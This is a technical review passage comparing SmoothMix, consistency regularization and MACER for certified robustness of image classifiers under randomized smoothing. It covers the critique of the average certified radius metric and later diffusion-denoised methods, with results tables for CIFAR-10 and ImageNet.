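Consistency regularization concerns noisy copies of the image itself. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, look further away, at nearby inputs that the smoothed classifier assigns to another class. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.50, searched for adversarial examples within increasing distances of each test image, and measured the average share of votes for the true class and for the strongest other class:

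| Maximum distance | True class | Strongest other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image) | 66.4% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 82.0% |

At distances of 3 or more, the classifier is more confident in a wrong class than it was in the right one on the clean image. Some of the altered images look like another class. Others have only lost the features of the original and contain nothing that justifies a confident prediction.

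Jeong and colleagues hypothesize that this over-confidence limits the radius at the original image. Geometry gives this some support, because the prediction is constant within a certified radius. Regions with different predictions therefore cannot overlap, and a large region around the adversarial example leaves less space for one around the original. But the average figures suggest there is enough space for both. At σ = 0.50, a vote share of 82% certifies a radius of only about 0.46, around a point that may be as far as 5 from the original. The effect of reducing the over-confidence in training is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis.

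### The SmoothMix algorithm

For an image x with label y, one training step runs as follows:

1. Draw m noise samples and a mixing ratio ρ, uniformly from 0 to 1/2.
2. Average the softmax outputs over the m noisy copies of x to get F̂(x).
3. Starting from x, take T steps of gradient ascent on −ln F̂_y, each of length α. This lowers the average probability of the true class and ends at an adversarial example x̃.
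4. Form the mixed image x_mix = (1 − ρ)x + ρx̃.
5. Form its target y_mix = (1 − ρ)F̂(x) + ρ/C, where C is the number of classes and 1/C stands for the uniform distribution.
6. Add the m noise samples to both images and update the network to reduce

(1/m) Σⱼ [CE(F(x + δⱼ), y) + λ · CE(F(x_mix + δⱼ), y_mix)],

where the second argument of CE is the target.

Suppose there are ten classes, ρ is 0.4, and F̂(x) gives the true class 0.80 and a rival 0.15. The target for the true class is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, and for the rival it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.13. The other eight classes share the remaining 0.35. Blending with the uniform distribution never changes which class has the highest probability, but it lowers the network's target confidence as the image moves towards x̃.

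The limit of 1/2 on ρ keeps the mixed image in the half of the line closer to x. Some adversarial examples still look like the original class, and a nearly uniform target would be wrong for them. The target starts from the network's own prediction, so the label enters only through the first term of the loss.

Jeong and colleagues call SmoothMix "a novel adversarial training method", and it searches for adversarial examples with the same soft-smoothed objective as SmoothAdv. SmoothAdv keeps the adversarial example within a distance ε and trains the network to give it the original label, whereas SmoothMix sets no such distance and trains on blends with a softened target. Its search still cannot go further than αT, because it takes T steps of length α. In the CIFAR-10 experiments at σ = 0.50, α was 1.0 and T was 4, so the limit was 4.

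SmoothMix has an optional one-step adversary that brings it closer to SmoothAdv. It replaces x with the point reached after the first ascent step, in both the classification term and the blend, so the network trains on an unblended adversarial example with the true label. This adds almost no computation because the search has already computed that point.

With m = 2 and T = 4, the search takes about 8 forward and backward passes per image and the weight update another 4. Consistency regularization needs 2 passes in total, and the best SmoothAdv setting at this noise level needs 22.

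### Accuracy, radius and the norm limit

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, SmoothMix reached an ACR of 0.715 and a clean accuracy of 65.0%, close to that of Gaussian training. Adding the one-step adversary raised ACR to 0.737 but lowered clean accuracy to 61.8%. The adversary also raised ACR at σ = 1.00, from 0.725 to 0.773, but reduced it at σ = 0.25, from 0.553 to 0.548.

The MNIST results at σ = 1.00 are more reliable because Jeong and colleagues trained five networks with each method. SmoothMix with λ = 5 and the one-step adversary had a mean ACR of 1.821, against 1.779 for SmoothAdv and 1.738 for consistency regularization, with standard deviations of about 0.002. In the single-run results, most of SmoothMix's advantage over SmoothAdv was at large radii. Its certified accuracy at radius 2.50 was 29.3%, against 22.2% for SmoothAdv, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 93.3% against 95.8%. The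 comparison omits the combination of SmoothAdv and consistency regularization, which had a mean ACR of 1.816 in the consistency paper's *Supplementary Material*, only 0.005 below SmoothMix.

An ablation on MNIST at σ = 1.00 tested whether distant adversarial examples matter. Jeong and colleagues imposed a maximum distance on the search and retrained:

| Maximum distance | ACR |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.723 |
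| 4 | 1.751 |
| 6 | 1.778 |
| 8 | 1.788 |
| None | 1.789 |

ACR rises steadily with the distance, which supports the claim that distant examples are useful. The last two rows are the same experiment, because eight steps of length 1.0 cannot go beyond 8. The ablation therefore favours a large limit but does not test an unlimited search. The number of steps mattered much less than their total length, since a single step of length 8 reduced ACR only slightly.

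### Is the gain over consistency regularization real?

The SmoothMix paper presents its CIFAR-10 result at σ = 0.50 as an improvement in the best ACR from 0.720 to 0.737. According to its appendix, the 0.720 comes from consistency regularization with λ = 10 and an entropy weight of 0.5. The published consistency paper reports only one network with Gaussian training plus consistency for this architecture and noise level, and it uses the same settings. But a network with λ = 20 in that paper's preprint had already reached 0.737. The published version uses a revised loss and no longer includes that network.

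| Training (CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50) | Clean accuracy | r = 0.50 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.50 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 |
| SmoothAdv, best ACR | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 |
| Consistency, published, λ = 10 | 64.3% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 22.8% | 0.720 |
| Consistency, preprint, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 0.725 |
| Consistency, preprint, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 |
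| SmoothMix | 65.0% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 23.5% | 0.715 |
| SmoothMix, one-step adversary | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% | 0.737 |

A SmoothMix network and a consistency network tie for the highest ACR, 0.737. The SmoothMix network is 2.8 points ahead in clean accuracy, and the consistency network is 1.3 points ahead in certified accuracy at radius 1.50. Without the one-step adversary, SmoothMix has about the same clean accuracy as the preprint's λ = 10 network and a slightly lower ACR. Each row is a single training run, so SmoothMix's advantage in clean accuracy is tentative.

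The choice of SmoothAdv baseline matters more at σ = 1.00. The SmoothMix paper reports an ACR of 0.773 for SmoothMix and 0.660 for a SmoothAdv network trained with the same attack radius at every noise level. The best SmoothAdv network in the consistency paper reached 0.785 and had slightly higher clean accuracy than SmoothMix.

On ImageNet, SmoothMix narrowly has the highest ACR at both noise levels, with 0.846 against 0.825 for SmoothAdv at σ = 0.50 and 1.047 against 1.040 at σ = 1.00. To save computation, Jeong and colleagues used one noise sample and one step of length 8. They also trained on the one-step adversary with the true label, after pulling it back to within a distance of 1.0, so this version does have a norm limit. The evaluation covers 500 images. Judging from the reported accuracies, the standard error of each ACR at σ = 0.50 is about 0.04, twice the gap between SmoothMix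 and SmoothAdv.

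## Do these objectives make classifiers more robust, or only on easy inputs?

The previous sections ranked networks mainly by ACR, the mean certified radius over the test set, as most papers in this field do. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 conference papers on general-purpose randomized smoothing from 2020 to 2024. Ten customized the network and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those, including the MACER, consistency and SmoothMix papers, relied on ACR without showing higher certified accuracy at every radius.

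Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using ACR. They argue that training can raise a network's ACR by making it more confident on easy inputs, which it already classifies correctly under most noise draws, while it misclassifies more of the hard inputs.

### A useless classifier with a high ACR

Their theorem concerns classifiers that give the same answer to every input. For any target value, some classifier of this kind has an ACR above the target if the certification budget is large enough. The proof takes a dataset with K classes and a classifier that always returns the most common one. This classifier is right on at least 1/K of the inputs, and for those inputs every noisy copy gets the correct label. With N samples, each of them has a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), so

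ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

which grows without limit as N increases.

The growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a constant classifier certified with 100,000 samples has an ACR of 0.19, about a third of what Gaussian training achieves. Matching Gaussian training would take more than 10²⁹ samples. The theorem therefore shows a flaw in the definition of ACR but does not explain any published result. Even the consistency network that collapsed at λ = 40 had a much lower ACR than Gaussian training.

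With two classes, the problem appears at small budgets. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset at σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, so it gets half the inputs right with p_A = 1. The other gets every input right with p_A = 0.9.

| Certification budget | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
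| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and above 200 samples the constant classifier stays ahead. Its radius keeps growing with the number of samples, while the other classifier's radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), about 1.28. At 100,000 samples, the constant classifier's ACR is about 1.9, compared with about 1.26 for the other classifier.

The same imbalance affects ordinary networks at a fixed budget. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, the same gain as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An increase that leaves p_A below one half adds nothing to the radius. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make the increase from 0.99 to 0.999 easier to achieve. It requires correcting nine tenths of the remaining errors.

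### What happens to hard inputs

None of the three objectives contains ACR itself, so only experiments can show whether they favour easy inputs. MACER is the most likely to do so by design, since its radius penalty applies only to correctly classified inputs. Sun and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 networks from each method, using the released versions where these existed. At σ = 0.5 they found:

| Training | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.75 |
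|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, m = 4 | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 12.0% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 16.0% |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 55.2% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 20.5% |

The methods with higher ACRs have lower clean accuracy and higher accuracy at radius 1.75. Out of every 1,000 test images, the SmoothMix network classifies 81 fewer correctly than the Gaussian network but certifies 157 more at that radius. All three methods already certify more images than Gaussian training at radius 0.50, which requires a p_A of about 0.84. They also leave more images than Gaussian training does with a p_A near 0, and more with a p_A near 1. On ImageNet, they leave more images with a p_A below one half.

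The Gaussian baseline here is stronger than the original papers' baseline, which used one noisy copy per image and had a clean accuracy of 65.7% and an ACR of 0.525. Compared with that baseline, consistency regularization would seem to lower clean accuracy by 1.6 points instead of 4.6. The new baseline also uses more computation than consistency regularization, which needs only two copies. At σ = 1.00 the extra copies do not raise the baseline's ACR, but the loss of clean accuracy is larger. Clean accuracy is 51.5% with Gaussian training, 45.7% with consistency regularization, 42.4% with SmoothMix and 39.5% with MACER.

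Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly easy inputs (p_A above 0.5) and hard ones (p_A below 0.5) influence the weights, by comparing the average size of the loss gradient on each. For networks trained at σ = 0.5, the ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for Gaussian training, 0.78 for consistency regularization and 0.99 for SmoothMix. They did not report a ratio for MACER. CAT-RS, a 2023 method that adapts the objective to each input, had the highest ratio, 4.28.

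These ratios show a shift towards easy inputs, but consistency regularization still produces larger gradients on hard inputs, and SmoothMix's gradients are about the same size on both. The ratio is also a poor predictor of how much clean accuracy a method loses. CAT-RS has a ratio four times as large as SmoothMix's, but its clean accuracy is higher, at 62.3% compared with 60.6%.

An average can also hide differences between classes. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, measured certified accuracy on the worst of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They tested Gaussian training and SmoothAdv but none of the three methods discussed here. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, SmoothAdv raised overall certified accuracy from 23.4% to 31.0%, while the worst class stayed at 2%. At the same σ and radius 0.12,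 overall accuracy was almost equal, but the worst class had 26% with SmoothAdv and 36% with Gaussian training. When σ was also 0.12, SmoothAdv did better on the worst class, with 46% against 38%. With only 50 test images per class, these results are suggestive at best.

### Raising ACR by neglecting hard inputs

If neglecting hard inputs is enough to raise ACR, a method that does so deliberately should match the specialized objectives. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to Gaussian training. At σ = 0.5 they were:

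1. After 70 of the 150 epochs, drop every training image with an estimated p_A below 0.4. This removed about 20% of the images.
2. Every ten epochs, estimate p_A again from 16 noisy copies, and show the images with larger estimated radii more often. An image that the network gets right on all 16 copies appears about 1.6 times as often as one with a small radius.
3. Replace random noise with adversarial noise. If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, take up to six gradient steps towards noise that causes an error, keeping the length of the noise vector fixed. Vectors of equal length have the same probability density under the Gaussian distribution. Copies that the network already gets wrong stay as they are.

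Sun and colleagues' method reached an ACR of 0.760, higher than MACER, consistency regularization and SmoothMix, and marginally above CAT-RS at 0.757. Three runs with different random seeds averaged 0.759, with a standard deviation of 0.001. On ImageNet, they left out the reweighting to save time, and the method reached 0.842 at σ = 0.5, just below SmoothMix's 0.846.

The separate effects of the changes complicate the argument:

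| Changes to Gaussian training (σ = 0.5) | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, m = 4 | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 4.8% |
| Dropping and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 9.3% |
| Adversarial noise | 0.701 | 63.4% | 56.2% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| All three | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 23.0% |

Dropping the hard training images and reweighting the rest barely lowered clean accuracy and improved certified accuracy at every larger radius. These two changes alone nearly match MACER's ACR of 0.680, with clean accuracy almost four points higher. The large drops in clean accuracy occur with adversarial noise, especially when it is combined with reweighting. At σ = 1.00, however, dropping and reweighting lower clean accuracy from 51.5% to 48.8%.

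The replication therefore shows that a high ACR is possible without any effort on hard inputs, but it does not show that MACER, consistency regularization and SmoothMix get their gains in the same way, or that less effort on hard training images causes a network to fail on hard test images.

### The gains at large radii

Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, because the newer methods certify more images at large radii. Someone who needs protection at radius 1.75 is much better off with SmoothMix, which certifies 20.5% of images at that radius, than with Gaussian training, which certifies 4.8%.

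A user who needs a large radius could also choose a higher noise level, which is the basis of the first metric that Sun and colleagues propose. For a fixed certification budget, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. Applied to their own CIFAR-10 results, this metric favours the specialized objectives:

| Training, best of three noise levels | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.75 | r = 2.50 |
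|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, m = 4 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 21.1% | 13.8% |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 35.9% | 19.6% | 11.6% |
| SmoothMix | 77.1% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 37.6% | 20.8% | 13.6% |

Gaussian training is ahead only in clean accuracy. For users who know the radius they need and can choose σ to suit it, any of the three methods does better than Gaussian training from radius 0.25 upwards. The loss on hard inputs matters most to users who must use one noise level for all purposes, or who expect few attacks and mainly want correct answers.

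For comparisons meant to hold at any budget, Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of p_A, estimated from many samples. One network is then better than another only if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its test images has a p_A above that threshold. Gaussian training has the largest share for thresholds from 0.5 to about 0.65 at all three noise levels, so no specialized method is strictly better than it by this standard.

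The distribution also lets a user work out certified accuracy for fewer samples without running the network again. Suppose someone at σ = 1.00 can draw only 100 samples per image, accepts a 1% chance of error and needs a radius of 0.5. The required p_A is then about 0.81, compared with 0.69 for unlimited samples. The user reads off the share of images with p_A above 0.81, which is 31.6% for the network from the replication.

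### Where the three methods stand now

Some of the researchers behind consistency regularization and SmoothMix also developed CAT-RS, the method with the highest gradient ratio. According to *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), CAT-RS uses the network's current accuracy on noisy copies of an image to estimate how many of them still show the right class, then sets the image's target robustness accordingly. In Sun and colleagues' comparison at σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has higher certified accuracy than SmoothMix at every radius, but its clean accuracy is 6.4 points lower than that of Gaussian training.

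Much recent work avoids training a classifier on noisy images. Lin and colleagues consider the need for this training a main limitation of randomized smoothing because it takes extra computation, lowers clean accuracy and prevents existing classifiers from being certified directly. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced diffusion-denoised smoothing, which puts a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The classifier can be a large network pre-trained on other data.

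At high noise levels, the denoiser sometimes produces an image that looks like a different class. Jang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the classifier only on denoised copies that it still classifies correctly. This again leaves out hard cases, and again ACR rises while clean accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, their full method has an ACR of 0.784 and a clean accuracy of 48.1%, compared with 0.633 and 54.4% for fine-tuning on all denoised copies. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead search for noise that makes the denoised image hard to classify, then fine-tune on the result.

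Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, do without a separate denoiser. They pre-train one network to represent an image similarly at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to classify. Their CIFAR-10 table and that of Hedayatnia and colleagues both include the three older methods, with the best noise level for each radius:

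| Method | Base classifier | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACER | ResNet-110 | 71.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Consistency | ResNet-110 | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| SmoothMix | ResNet-110 | 67.9% | 57.9% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Lei and colleagues | Vision transformer, 90 million parameters | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ResNet-110 with a diffusion denoiser | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

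The MACER figures are the ones originally reported, and Jeong and Shin got lower figures when they tested the networks on the full test set. Both newer methods were tested on only 500 images, which gives a standard error of about two points, so Lei and colleagues' small lead at radius 1.00 is within the margin of error. Hedayatnia and colleagues' 8-point lead there is more convincing, and they achieved it with a tenth of the usual certification budget.

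At even larger radii, the older objectives remain competitive on CIFAR-10. Jang and colleagues' classifier, which was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger image collection, certifies 80.3% of images at radius 0.25. At radius 1.50 it certifies 23.5%, less than consistency regularization (29.9%), SmoothMix (25.7%) or MACER (25.0%).

On ImageNet, the older methods have clearly lower certified accuracy than the newer ones, but the systems differ too much in size and pre-training to tell whether the newer training objectives are better. At radius 1.0, the older methods reach 43% to 44%, compared with 51.2% for Lei and colleagues and 60.1% for Jang and colleagues. At radius 2.0, the older methods reach 24% to 26%, compared with 32.6% and 39.4%. The older methods use a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters, while Lei and colleagues use a transformer with 177 million. Jang and colleagues combine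 a classifier of 87 million parameters, pre-trained on a huge set of captioned images, with a denoiser of 552 million.

Newer systems also use consistency regularization. Lei and colleagues fine-tune their network with this loss. They found it difficult to train a transformer from scratch with it, but the network converged smoothly after their pre-training.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use consistency regularization for a different task, training a second network to choose the noise level for each input. The system can then use low noise where a small radius is enough and high noise where a large one is possible. The choice must not change within the certified radius, so the second network is also smoothed and certified, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev chose consistency regularization because it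 is the fastest of the competitive objectives, and note that others would also work. Adding the loss slightly lowers the system's certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones.

On CIFAR-10, their fine-tuned system has a clean accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 64.1% for the consistency network at σ = 0.5. But it certifies only 45.3% of images at radius 0.50 and 17.8% at radius 1.25, where the consistency network certifies 50.3% and 29.1%. The new system used 10,000 samples and the consistency network used 100,000, but that difference is unlikely to explain gaps this large. In another experiment, the system sends each input to one of two specialized classifiers. The stronger one at large radii comes from the earlier study of ACR and was trained with a method designed to neglect hard inputs.
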